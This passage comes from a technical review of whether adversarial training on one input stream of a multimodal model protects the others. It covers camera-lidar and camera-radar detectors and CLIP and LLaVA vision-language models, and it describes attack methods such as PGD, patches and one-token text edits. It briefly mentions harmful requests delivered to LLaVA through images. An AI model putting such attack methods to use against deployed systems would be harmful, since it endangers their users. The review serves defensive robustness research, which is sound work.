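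This indifference comes from the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which leads to a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. That sum is the same whether a weight of 4 sits on one copy of a signal or is split evenly over two. Lasso, a standard regression method, uses the same kind of penalty, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and Lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients on a diabetes dataset. If each stream instead has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, joint training favours the even split, because the penalty from the joint attack is $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ for the even split and $1 + \sqrt{17} \approx 5.1$ for the lopsided one. Random noise on both streams also favours the even split, with a penalty of 10 against 18.

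An even split is not always the best one, though. Let $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 3$ and $b_3 = 4$, so that stream 2 carries more private information. Under random noise the even split costs 5 on stream 1 and 13 on stream 2. Kim and Ghosh minimise the larger of the two costs, and their appendix gives the solution

$$g_1 = \frac{b_3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{b_2^2 - b_1^2}{b_3^2}\right) = 3, \qquad g_2 = 1,$$

with a cost of 10 on both streams. (The formula in the paper's main text omits the factor $b_3$.)

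A developer who saw that noise causes a loss of 5 on stream 1 and 13 on stream 2 might train on stream 2 alone, since it is the weaker one. This would help at first, and by the time $g_2$ had fallen to 1, the larger of the two losses would be down to 10. But training would continue to reduce $g_2$ to 0, where noise causes a loss of 9 on stream 2 and 17 on stream 1. Stream 1 would then be weaker than stream 2 was before the training.

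The formula holds only if $b_2^2 - b_1^2$ lies between $-b_3^2$ and $b_3^2$. Outside that range, no split can balance the streams. With $b_2 = 5$, the damage from noise is 25 on stream 2 and only 17 on stream 1, even after all the shared weight has moved to stream 1. The remaining weakness comes from information that only stream 2 has, and the developer can reduce this weakness only by giving up some of that information or measuring it more robustly.

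### When both streams can gain

Now suppose the split stays fixed at 2 and 2, and both streams pass through a shared layer that multiplies the output by a gain $c$. Training can then reduce the effect of noise in stream 1 only by lowering $c$, which reduces the effect of noise in stream 2 by the same factor.

This extension of the linear model is easy to work through. Let the three signals be independent with variance 1 and return to $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $b_3 = 4$, so the target has variance $1 + 1 + 16 = 18$. Training with noise on stream 1 minimises

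$$18(1 - c)^2 + 5c^2,$$

where the first term is the error on clean data. The minimum is at $c = 18/23 \approx 0.78$. Total error under noise falls from 5 to 3.9 on both streams, although the training never disturbed stream 2. In exchange, the error on clean data rises from 0 to 0.85.

If training can also change the split, it again moves the shared weight to stream 2. The gain settles at about 0.95, and the error under noise on stream 2 rises to 15.3. A shared gain therefore gives positive transfer only if something prevents or discourages that shift in weight.

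A lower gain improves a classifier's accuracy under attack only if the shared layer dampens the perturbation more than it dampens the signal. Multiplying all the class scores by 0.78 leaves the highest score the highest, so the model becomes less confident but the same attacks still succeed.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, make this precise for a model with a separate encoder for each stream and a linear classifier on the joined features. Let $M$ be the margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores its closest rival on clean inputs. Let $\eta_i$ be the sensitivity of stream $i$, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in that stream. It is the product of how heavily the classifier weights the stream's features and how quickly those features respond to the input. They prove that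 an attack on stream $i$ alone needs a change of $\ell_2$ size

$$r_i \ge \frac{M}{\eta_i}.$$

The streams share one margin, $M$, but each has its own sensitivity. The guaranteed radius for stream 2 is $M/\eta_2$, where $\eta_2$ is that stream's sensitivity. Training on stream 1 therefore raises this radius if $M$ grows by a larger factor than $\eta_2$ does, and lowers it if $M$ grows by a smaller factor. In a hypothetical model with $M = 6$ and $\eta_2 = 2$, the radius for stream 2 is 3.

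- If training moves weight onto stream 2, raising $\eta_2$ to 3 while $M$ stays at 6, the radius falls to 2.
- If training improves the features so that $M$ rises to 8 and $\eta_2$ only to 2.2, the radius rises to about 3.6.
- If $M$ falls to 5 and $\eta_2$ does not change, the radius falls to 2.5. Stream 2 has then lost protection although the model processes it exactly as before.

These are guaranteed minimums. The smallest attack that works may be larger and may not rise or fall with them. *SAGG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives another guarantee from the margin and each stream's sensitivity, also for models with separate encoders and a shared linear classifier.

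Experiments with sound and video give this account some indirect support. Yang, Wei and colleagues built a training method that enlarges the margin of the less reliable stream and then reweights the streams to raise the guarantee. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of short clips, a version that used no attacks in training raised clean accuracy from 64.3% to 75.8%, accuracy under video attacks from 61.6% to 68.2%, and accuracy under audio attacks from 11.0% to 32.7%. The video attack lowered accuracy by 2.7 points before the change and 7.6 points after it, so the model had become more sensitive to video but was still more accurate under attack. The theory allows this when the margin grows faster than the sensitivity. The experiments don't test transfer directly, because nobody trained a model against attacks on one stream and then tested it against attacks on the other.

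In the same experiments, ordinary adversarial training on both streams raised accuracy to 63.2% under video attacks and 36.9% under audio attacks. The gain for audio was large, but accuracy under audio attacks was still 26 points lower, so joint training did not fully balance the streams.

### Disagreement and stability

A fusion layer can also protect a model by detecting that its inputs disagree. In the defence by Yang, Lin and colleagues, a small extra network compares the features from $k$ streams and outputs $k + 1$ probabilities, one for each stream being inconsistent with the rest and one for all of them being clean. To learn all $k + 1$ outputs, the network needs training examples in which each stream in turn is the inconsistent one.

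Training on one stream provides only part of that lesson. If every attack in training alters the camera input, the correct response whenever camera and lidar disagree is to rely on the lidar. A fusion layer that learns this rule will still rely on the lidar when an attacker has altered it, so the ability to resolve conflicts can itself cause negative transfer. With only two streams, the layer can't identify the false one from disagreement alone and would have to detect something unusual in the features themselves. A third stream would allow a majority vote.

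Another option is to penalise instability directly. Zhang and colleagues approximate the increase in loss from a small attack as a sum with one term per stream,

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \,\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F\, \|x_m\|_F,$$

where $w_m$ is the share of the attack budget spent on stream $m$ and $\nabla_{x_m} L$ measures how the loss responds to that stream's features. Adversarial training on one stream reduces one of these terms and leaves the rest unconstrained. Their method adds a penalty on the gradient norm of every stream, so shifting sensitivity from one stream to another is no longer free. They kept the feature size $\|x_m\|_F$ out of the penalty because training could otherwise shrink the features towards zero and make them uninformative. Since the penalty is a sum, it can still fall while one stream's term rises, and a developer would need to check each stream separately.

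### Early and late fusion, frozen and trainable encoders

These mechanisms lead to different predictions for different designs. According to *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022), late fusion in the linear case is early fusion with the weights between streams set to zero, so early fusion can shift weight in every way that late fusion can, and in others. Early fusion also has more shared layers. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows that the output of a simple two-layer network with late fusion by concatenation separates into one part for each stream. Such a network has no shared layer whose gain could protect both streams, so late fusion needs further layers after the streams are joined for that mechanism to work.

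*Freezing* an encoder means keeping its weights fixed during adversarial training. If both encoders in a late-fusion model are frozen, the head can still reweight their features, so negative transfer remains possible. In Yang, Wei and colleagues' model, freezing everything except the attacked stream's encoder keeps the other stream's sensitivity fixed, so transfer can come only through the margin.

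When all encoders are trainable, training against attacks on one stream also changes the encoders of the others. *SAGG* explains that each encoder's update depends on the error at the fused output, which a corrupted stream changes. A camera attack that makes the detector miss a car therefore also pushes the lidar encoder to give stronger evidence of a car, even though the lidar data is clean. Stronger evidence raises the margin, which protects both streams, but it may also make the output more sensitive to changes in the lidar. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

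| Mechanism | Early fusion | Late fusion, frozen encoders | Late fusion, trainable encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight moves to the other stream | Negative, starting in the first layer | Negative, but only the head can shift | Negative, in both encoders and head |
| Shared gain falls | Positive, since nearly all layers are shared | Positive if the head has shared layers after the join | Positive but weaker, since the encoders offer other ways to reduce the loss |
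| Fusion layer learns from disagreement | Little effect, with no separate features to compare | Negative if training attacks one stream, positive if it attacks each in turn | As with frozen encoders, but the features being compared also change |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and the score under attack shows only their net effect. Measuring clean accuracy and the model's reliance on each stream helps distinguish them. A weight shift reduces reliance on the attacked stream and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, whereas a lower shared gain reduces clean accuracy and barely changes the relative reliance on each stream.

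Shared layers do not reliably protect all the streams that pass through them. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) argues that fused models can lose whole streams partly because some neurons in the fusion head respond to features from several streams, which makes the streams interfere with one another. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tested models that map images, sound and other data into one feature space, and found that robustness varied with the type of input. Those models had no defence, so the result describes their initial weaknesses, not whether protection transfers between streams.

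### Where the linear model stops being a guide

In the linear model, the weights that carry shared information are known exactly during training. Kim and Ghosh point out that these weights are hard to identify in a real network, and that the features can change along with the weights that combine them. When they trained detectors against random noise, training the whole network worked better overall than adjusting only the fusion layers. Learning more robust features for stream 1 reduces the need to rely more on stream 2, so the linear model probably overstates the harm when a network can learn such features.

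In the linear model, a change to stream 1 also does the same damage whatever stream 2 contains. This isn't true of a transformer, in which the content of each input helps determine how much attention the others receive. An attack on the sound can therefore change how the transformer processes the video, so a fixed pair of weights can't describe how much it relies on each.

Yang, Wei and colleagues also tried their method on an audio-video transformer, which their theory does not cover. They could apply only the step that enlarges the margins. On VGGSound, another dataset of clips, accuracy under their stronger attack went from 43.1% to 42.8% for video and from 22.8% to 23.7% for audio. The late-fusion model on Kinetics-Sounds gained 6.6 points for video and 21.7 for audio, but it used both steps and different data, so the architecture may explain only part of the difference.

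## Camera and lidar detectors: what training on one sensor did to the other

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of cross-stream transfer in driving. They trained camera-lidar detectors against attacks on one sensor and then attacked the other. The training usually lowered the detectors' scores under attacks on the other sensor, and training on image attacks did more harm than training on lidar attacks. Some of that harm was a general loss of accuracy that also appeared on clean data.

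### Three detectors and six kinds of training

Two of the detectors were the YOLOv4 models with early and late fusion described earlier, which detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The third was AVOD, an older detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then refines them. AVOD detects only cars and takes the lidar data as an overhead map of the scene instead of a depth map aligned with the photograph.

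The researchers used two public driving datasets, Waymo and KITTI. They took only front-camera images from Waymo, trained on a tenth of the frames, and tested on the first frame of each validation sequence, which gave 202 test samples. They drew 118 validation samples at random from KITTI for the attacks. They ran the YOLO models on both datasets and AVOD only on KITTI.

Lidar attacks moved points in 3D space, and the researchers then rebuilt the depth map from those points, so the attacks never edited it directly. For testing, the researchers used PGD attacks designed to increase the error in the position and size of the boxes, not to lower the detector's confidence.

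Attacks in training and testing altered either the whole input or only the boxes around cars. Training attacks targeted the image, the lidar or both, which made six training regimes. The training budgets were 2 colour units for the image and 0.3 metres for the lidar, but the researchers halved the lidar budget for AVOD because it was much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. They tested the models over a range of budgets.

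The table summarises the Waymo results for the two YOLO models. "Higher" and "lower" compare each hardened detector with its undefended version under the same attack. A dash means the paper's text gives no number.

| Attacks used in training | Clean mAP (early / late fusion) | Score under image attacks | Score under lidar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 / 0.350 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Whole image | 0.200 / – | Early: lower at most budgets. Late: higher, but only against whole-image attacks | Much lower |
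| Image inside car boxes | – / – | Little or no gain | Lower, by a smaller amount |
| Whole lidar | 0.301 / 0.295 | Lower | Early: higher against whole-lidar attacks. Both: lower against car-box attacks |
| Lidar inside car boxes | 0.338 / 0.331 | Early: lower. Late: unchanged | Early: higher against whole-lidar attacks. Both: lower against car-box attacks |
| Image and lidar together | – / – | Early: slightly higher against whole-image attacks. Late: lower | Higher against whole-lidar attacks, lower against car-box attacks |

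### Did the training protect its own sensor?

Training on whole-image attacks failed to protect the early-fusion detector even against image attacks. The trained model scored below the undefended one except at very large attack budgets, where every model did badly. The late-fusion detector became more robust to whole-image attacks, but not to image attacks inside car boxes. Training on attacks inside car boxes gave little protection against either kind of image attack, but it did less damage than training on whole-image attacks. The models trained on car-box attacks were also much more robust to those attacks than the models trained on whole-image attacks.

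Whole-image training also cut the early-fusion detector's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "adversarial overfitting", in which the detector becomes too cautious, and they illustrate it with a late-fusion model that draws a huge box around a car. Oversized boxes can lower average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if its box matches the true box closely enough. A box that contains the car but is 20% too wide and 20% too tall has an intersection over union of 1/1.44, or about 0.69, so it fails a threshold of 0.7. Some of the lost mAP may therefore come from cars that the detector found but outlined badly.

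On Waymo, a camera-only YOLO model did better. Whole-image training made it more robust to whole-image attacks up to a budget of about 5, and its clean accuracy fell by a similar amount or less. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to fusion. Their clean scores on KITTI fit that conclusion less well, because the camera-only model lost the most there, dropping 0.095 mAP (from 0.441 to 0.346), compared with 0.067 for early fusion and 0.047 for late fusion.

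Lidar training worked better on its own sensor. Early-fusion models trained on either version of the lidar attack became clearly more robust to whole-lidar attacks. But when the test attack could move only points inside the bounding boxes around cars, the undefended detector beat every adversarially trained one.

That last result is probably less alarming than it looks. The undefended detector was already quite robust to lidar attacks inside car boxes. When an attack does little damage, the models' ranking mostly follows their clean accuracy, and the undefended model had the highest. The attack also doesn't alter the lidar points on most pedestrians and cyclists, and those two classes make up two thirds of the mAP.

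### Attacks on the other sensor

Adversarial training on whole-image attacks sharply lowered performance under both kinds of lidar attack, though early fusion generally kept more of its performance than late fusion did. Training on image attacks inside car boxes also left the detectors worse under lidar attacks than they were without adversarial training, but the drop was smaller.

Detectors trained on lidar attacks and tested with image attacks showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Most scored below the undefended detectors. The exception was the late-fusion detector trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which performed almost identically to the undefended late-fusion detector.

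Wang and colleagues call these losses negative externalities, but their size depends on whether one counts the drop in clean accuracy. After whole-image training, the early-fusion detector scored 0.161 mAP below the undefended one on clean data. A lidar attack would have to hurt the undefended model considerably more than the hardened one to close that gap. In an appendix, the researchers describe their lidar attacks on the Waymo models as ineffective, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. If so, most of the gap under lidar attacks probably already existed on clean data.

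Shifting weight from the camera to the lidar, as in the linear model, would barely change clean accuracy, so it cannot by itself explain the fall from 0.361 to 0.200. The early-fusion detector also gained no protection against most image attacks. Its losses under lidar attacks therefore look more like damage from failed training than a tradeoff for better protection against camera attacks.

Other rows of the table give better evidence of a true side effect, because the training achieved part of its purpose but lowered performance under attacks on the other sensor. Whole-image training protected the late-fusion detector against whole-image attacks, but its performance under lidar attacks fell sharply. Lidar training protected the early-fusion detector against whole-lidar attacks but lowered its performance under image attacks.

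The region that the attacker could alter in training mattered as much as the sensor. Whether training attacked the camera or the lidar, limiting the attack to car boxes caused smaller losses on the other sensor than attacking the whole input. It also preserved more clean accuracy. The early-fusion detector kept 0.338 mAP after lidar training inside car boxes and 0.301 after whole-lidar training. The paper doesn't separate these two effects, so the smaller loss on the other sensor may largely follow from the smaller loss of clean accuracy.

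### Training on both sensors at once

Wang and colleagues also tested Kim and Ghosh's proposal to train on all sources together, altering the image and the lidar in the same training examples.

On Waymo, joint training on both sensors gave better results than training on either one alone. Early-fusion detectors now beat their undefended versions under both whole-image and whole-lidar attacks, though the researchers describe the gains as not especially striking. Late-fusion detectors became more robust to whole-lidar attacks but remained worse than their undefended versions under image attacks. When the lidar attack was limited to car boxes, every jointly trained detector did worse than its undefended version, as had happened after training on lidar alone.

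Joint training inside car boxes almost always beat joint training on the whole input, even when the test attack covered the whole input. This surprised the researchers, since a model usually does best against the attack it trained on. One possible reason is again clean accuracy, since a detector that starts from a higher score can lose more to an attack and still end with the higher score.

### The same experiments on KITTI

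The KITTI results include clean scores for every model and training regime:

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image inside car boxes | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar inside car boxes | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
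| Both, inside car boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Every kind of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. In all nine comparisons, training on attacks confined to car boxes lowered it less than training on attacks across the whole input. Training on attacks against both sensors did not add together the losses from training on each alone. Joint training inside car boxes gave each detector its highest clean score of any adversarially trained version, though only by 0.004 to 0.006 over training on image attacks inside car boxes.

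The losses on KITTI were also much smaller than the worst one on Waymo. Whole-image training reduced the early-fusion detector's clean mAP by 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. The researchers trained the Waymo models from scratch but started the KITTI models from the corresponding Waymo weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the starting weights.

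Wang and colleagues report that attacks on the YOLO models led to mostly the same conclusions on KITTI as on Waymo. One difference was that the early-fusion detector resisted lidar attacks extremely well on KITTI. They suspect that it used the lidar even less than it did on Waymo. If so, it scored well under lidar attack because it relied so little on the lidar, not because it had learned a defence.

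AVOD gives a cleaner example of negative transfer because attacks on either sensor did serious damage before training. Training on either sensor made AVOD slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. Its lidar was more vulnerable than its camera. The researchers suggest this is because the overhead map preserves every movement of a lidar point, whereas projecting the points onto an image and filling the gaps smooths some movements away.

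The loss on the untrained sensor is harder to attribute to a collapse in clean accuracy here, because whole-image training lowered AVOD's clean score by only 8% and whole-lidar training by 12%. The small gain on one sensor, the loss on the other and the mild clean loss are close to what we would expect if training shifted AVOD's reliance between the sensors. The researchers did not measure AVOD's reliance on each sensor before and after training, which would be needed to confirm that explanation.

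Joint training on image and lidar attacks helped AVOD more than it helped the YOLO models. Compared with training on lidar attacks alone, it made AVOD much more robust to image attacks and left its robustness to lidar attacks about the same. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.672.

### How far to trust these results

The paper plots nearly all its results under attack as mAP against budget, and describes the comparisons with words such as "dramatic" and "tangible". It doesn't give a figure for transfer at each budget or separate lost clean accuracy from added sensitivity. A developer can learn the direction of the effects from it, but can't reliably estimate their size.

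The test sets are small, but a fall of 0.161 mAP on 202 frames is unlikely to be due to sampling, especially since the Waymo frames come from different sequences and so are not near-copies. Smaller changes could go undetected, so the late-fusion detector whose camera robustness appeared unchanged may have gained or lost a little. That result is worth repeating before anyone bases a training plan on it. The researchers do not describe repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a new random seed.

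The use of one-step attacks in training is a bigger concern, because it can cause the sudden collapse described earlier. The late-fusion detector improved under PGD after whole-image training, so its training cannot have collapsed completely. The early-fusion detector did not improve at most budgets, and a partial collapse could be one reason. Retraining it with several PGD steps would settle whether the problem is whole-image training or the one-step attacks. Until then, its failure to gain protection on the sensor attacked in training is weaker evidence than the cross-sensor losses of models that did gain protection.

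The early-fusion detector scored 0.338 after lidar training inside car boxes and 0.200 after whole-image training. Both runs used the same 25-epoch schedule, so the short schedule cannot explain the worst result, and the choice of attack must account for much of the difference.

The strength of the test attacks is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues also computed attacks on one model and replayed them on another. Replayed image attacks did less damage than attacks computed directly on the target, as expected if the direct search works. For lidar, replayed and direct attacks were equally ineffective. Either the YOLO models relied so little on lidar that no attack could do much, or the search failed to find the harmful changes. A stronger lidar attack might therefore change the lidar results, showing either more or less negative transfer.

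The paper is also inconsistent about its main claim. The body says that adversarial training on one sensor often makes the detector less robust to attacks on that sensor. The appendix, after the KITTI results, says that such training can provide robustness on that sensor, but that protecting the whole detector requires joint training. The appendix's claim fits the results for AVOD, and the body's claim fits those for early fusion on Waymo. Under both versions, training on one sensor leaves the other unprotected.

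The strongest part of the evidence is that cross-sensor losses appeared on two datasets, in two YOLO designs and in AVOD, which represents lidar differently and which the researchers trained on a different schedule. An artefact of Waymo or of YOLOv4 would not explain all of these losses. But one team ran every experiment, with the same one-step attack in training, and the detectors date from 2020 or earlier. The results support expecting, by default, zero or negative transfer between camera and lidar when training covers only one of them, but they do not establish how a current detector would respond.

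### Later work on sensors

A limited search of preprints found no later study that hardens a camera-lidar, camera-radar, RGB-thermal or RGB-depth model against attacks on one sensor and then attacks the other. In particular, it found no such test of current detectors that use transformers or merge the sensors in a bird's-eye view, a shared map of the scene from above. Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that research on defences for driving still concentrates on single-sensor models.

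In the closest later experiment, Yang and colleagues built a KITTI detector with three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. They froze the three encoders and trained the fusion layers against attacks on each input in turn. Because training covered attacks on every input, the experiment can't show whether protection transfers from one input to another, but it does show what wider coverage can achieve.

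Without a defence, the detector's average precision on cars was 93.5 on clean data. It fell to 14.3 under attacks on the colour image, 1.6 under attacks on the lidar depth map and 3.6 under attacks on the stereo depth map. With the fusion layers trained against attacks, it scored 90.6 on clean data and 85.1, 87.8 and 89.8 under the same three attacks, respectively. The researchers had to train only about 3.3% of the model's parameters this way.

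But covering every sensor was not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues also trained two older fusion designs on altered versions of each input. One, which used gates to control how much each input contributed, scored between 41.6 and 57.2 on cars under the three attacks. The other, based on Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, scored only 4.0 under colour-image attacks, below the undefended detector's 14.3, and its clean score dropped to 71.4. Much of the difference seems to come from the fusion layer's ability to identify and exclude the altered input.

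That task is harder for a camera-lidar detector, which has no third input to check when the two disagree. The experiment may also overstate how well the defence works, because its single-source attacks never altered the colour image and the stereo depth map together. A physical change to what the cameras see could alter both, since the stereo map is also computed from camera images.

Tu and colleagues also trained fused detectors adversarially, using conspicuous objects placed on car roofs. Such an object can affect the camera and lidar at the same time, so this doesn't cleanly test whether training on one sensor protects the other.

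Work on colour-and-depth cameras has not tested transfer, which would require attacking the depth stream of an adversarially trained model. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Their patch attacks altered only the colour image, because they argued that changing the depth would require an attacker to build physical objects. They also found that networks trained on depth had more similar internal layers than networks trained on colour, which they took as a sign that depth features are harder to attack. If that holds after adversarial training, hardening the colour stream might matter more than hardening depth.

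*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that a segmentation model combining colour and thermal images was vulnerable even to attacks on only one sensor. This result provides only an undefended baseline for testing whether adversarial training on one sensor protects the other.

The evidence on current camera-lidar detectors is much the same. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports camera-only attacks that succeeded against six of them, in one case lowering mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) compares two such detectors, BEVFusion and TransFusion, under attacks on each sensor and on both. BEVFusion proposes objects from camera and lidar features together, while TransFusion proposes them from lidar alone. BEVFusion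 was less robust than TransFusion to image attacks but more robust to attacks on the lidar points.

When the attacker could cover 10% of each object's box in the image with an adversarial patch, TransFusion still reached 46.5 mAP, while BEVFusion reached 29.1. The trade-off fits the idea that relying less on one sensor means relying more on the other, but it supports that idea only indirectly because it comes from comparing two designs, not from training one of them.

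The weaker sensor may also differ between recent detectors. In *AdvMTO* (2026), which tests adversarial objects placed in driving scenes, changing an object's shape suppressed detection by BEVFusion more than changing its colours did. Changing the colours had the larger effect on DeepInteraction, another camera-lidar detector. The two detectors could therefore have opposite weaknesses before any training against image attacks, and that training might also affect their robustness to lidar attacks differently.

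The imbalance between sensors seems larger in camera-radar models. Zhou and colleagues tested five, two for object detection and three for depth estimation, and found that disturbing the radar had a smaller effect than disturbing the camera. They attribute this partly to steps that filter radar points or give them less weight when they conflict with the camera. Adversarial training on the camera could make such a model rely more on radar and so weaken a safeguard that now limits radar attacks, but nobody appears to have tested this prediction. As future work, Zhou and colleagues propose training with a mixture of clean inputs, corrupted camera inputs, corrupted radar inputs and missing sensors, then testing on disturbances not included in the training.

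## Image and text: vision-language models

The studies below harden two kinds of vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. CLIP combines the two streams only in that comparison. In LLaVA, the question-answering model described earlier, a projection layer passes the image encoder's output to a language model, which processes it together with the words of the prompt, so the two streams share many layers.

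Adversarial training on images has given CLIP little or no protection against attacks on text. Text-only safety training has made LLaVA much less likely to answer harmful requests delivered through images, but both the defence and the attack are of a different kind from those tested on CLIP.

### Image training and text attacks on CLIP

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP on four image-classification datasets and attacked each version through the image alone, the text alone, and both together. The image attack was PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255 of the pixel range. The text attack replaced one token, usually the class name, in the sentences that describe the classes.

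They compared four versions of CLIP: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on clean data, one trained with TeCoA (an existing method that attacks only images during training), and one trained with their own method, MMCoA, which attacks both images and text. The table gives accuracy in percent under the text attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Image attacks only | Image and text attacks |
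|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.7 (88.6) | 96.2 (97.0) | 92.0 (95.9) | 96.2 (96.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.2 (62.3) | 62.3 (85.2) | 57.0 (80.0) | 75.4 (81.5) |
| TinyImageNet | 19.7 (59.5) | 30.0 (79.0) | 25.1 (66.3) | 54.1 (76.1) |
| ImageNet | 13.7 (59.2) | 17.6 (64.6) | 15.8 (63.3) | 41.3 (67.8) |

Under text attacks, CLIP scored 1.8 to 5.3 points lower after image-only adversarial training than after fine-tuning on clean data, across all four datasets. The adversarially trained model still scored 2 to 20 points higher than the original CLIP, but because clean fine-tuning helped more, that gain comes from adapting CLIP to the dataset.

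The image-hardened model's drop in accuracy under text attack seems to come mostly from its lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the clean-tuned and image-hardened models both kept 38% of their clean accuracy under the text attack. The shares were also close on CIFAR-100 (73% and 71%) and ImageNet (27% and 25%). On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 points while accuracy under text attack fell by 4.2, so the hardened model had become more sensitive to changes in the text.

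These differences are small enough for training choices to matter. The researchers tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training length for each dataset. In an ablation in the same paper, they used other settings and trained with the image-attack loss alone, which works in the same way as TeCoA's. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under image attack was 22.1, compared with 49.0 for the tuned TeCoA, and accuracy under text attack was 16.3, compared with 19.7 for the original CLIP. So nearly the same method can do better or worse than the original CLIP under text attack, depending on the training settings.

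Image-only training greatly improved the weakest-stream score because CLIP originally had almost no robustness to image attacks. On ImageNet, the score rose from 0.8 to 15.8, and text replaced images as the weakest stream. MMCoA raised the score to 41.3.

Under the combined attack on ImageNet, accuracy was 1.8% for the original CLIP, 12.0% after image-only training and 30.0% after training on both streams. All three figures may be too high. The original CLIP scored only 0.8% under the image attack alone, but a worst-case combined attack should do at least as much damage, because it can leave the text unchanged. The researchers optimised the image changes against the original text, so altering the text afterwards may have made some of them less effective.

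The gain under text attacks disappeared on unfamiliar data. When TeCoA was trained on ImageNet, its average accuracy under text attack across 15 datasets never exceeded the original CLIP's, however much training data it used. Training on the full set lowered average clean accuracy from 63.1 to 54.3. Zhou, Bai and colleagues observed that accuracy under text attack closely followed clean accuracy in these tests, as one would expect if the image training left the text encoder's weaknesses largely unchanged.

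### Hardening the two encoders separately

A year later, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, found almost no transfer in either direction. They combined FARE, the hardened image encoder that appeared earlier inside LLaVA, with LEAF, their own hardened text encoder. FARE training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) \big\|_2^2,$$

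where $g_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original image encoder and $g_\omega$ is the one in training. The hardened encoder learns to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave to the clean one. LEAF does the same for sentences in which an attacker has changed one character. Since each encoder aims at its own old embeddings, a developer can harden one without touching the other and swap it in.

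The image test used ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. In the text test, the model sorted news articles from the AG-News dataset into four topics, each represented by a picture, while the attacker changed one character of the article. The table gives accuracy under attack for three sizes of CLIP (L, H and g).

| Hardened encoder | Image attack (L / H / g) | Text attack (L / H / g) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 37.6 / 35.8 |
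| Image | 47.6 / 48.4 / 41.8 | 44.5 / 37.5 / 32.9 |
| Text | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 60.1 / 50.2 / 47.4 |
| Both | 46.0 / 46.3 / 41.3 | 63.2 / 53.3 / 46.3 |

Transfer from image to text was −0.2, −0.1 and −2.9 points. The experiment's design makes a result near zero likely, because the attacked article passes through a text encoder that image training never changed. The only difference is in the embeddings of the four topic pictures, which FARE is designed to keep close to the originals. In the margin account given earlier, the text stream's sensitivity and the margin both barely change. Hardening the image encoder in this way doesn't protect the text, but does little damage to it.

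The zeros in the other direction are less informative. The ordinary image encoder already scored zero at this budget, so any harm or small benefit from a hardened text encoder would not have shown up in the test. The models with a hardened image encoder give a better comparison. Adding the hardened text encoder to them lowered accuracy under image attack by 1.6, 2.1 and 0.5 points. This is slightly negative transfer, and clean ImageNet accuracy fell by at least as much for L and g.

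The choice of text attack made a much larger difference. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any one-character change in training, clean ImageNet accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 65.5%, and accuracy under image attack also fell considerably. Excluding changes that create new English words avoided most of the loss. The loss probably occurs because changing one character can turn one object's name into another's, such as "goat" into "boat". Training that pulls the two words' embeddings together then makes it harder to tell pictures of goats from pictures of boats. Training against a badly chosen text attack can therefore reduce accuracy on images even if the image encoder never changes.

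The 2024 ablation also tested training on text attacks alone. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model reached 28.9% accuracy under image attack, above the original CLIP's 9.3% but far below the 63.9% achieved by clean fine-tuning. On the other three datasets it scored between 1% and 10%, about as low as CLIP with clean fine-tuning. Adding image attacks to the text training lowered accuracy under text attack by 8 to 9 points on those three datasets. Zhou, Bai and colleagues conclude that training on attacked images weakens the text defence, although the combined loss also gives each stream only half the weight.

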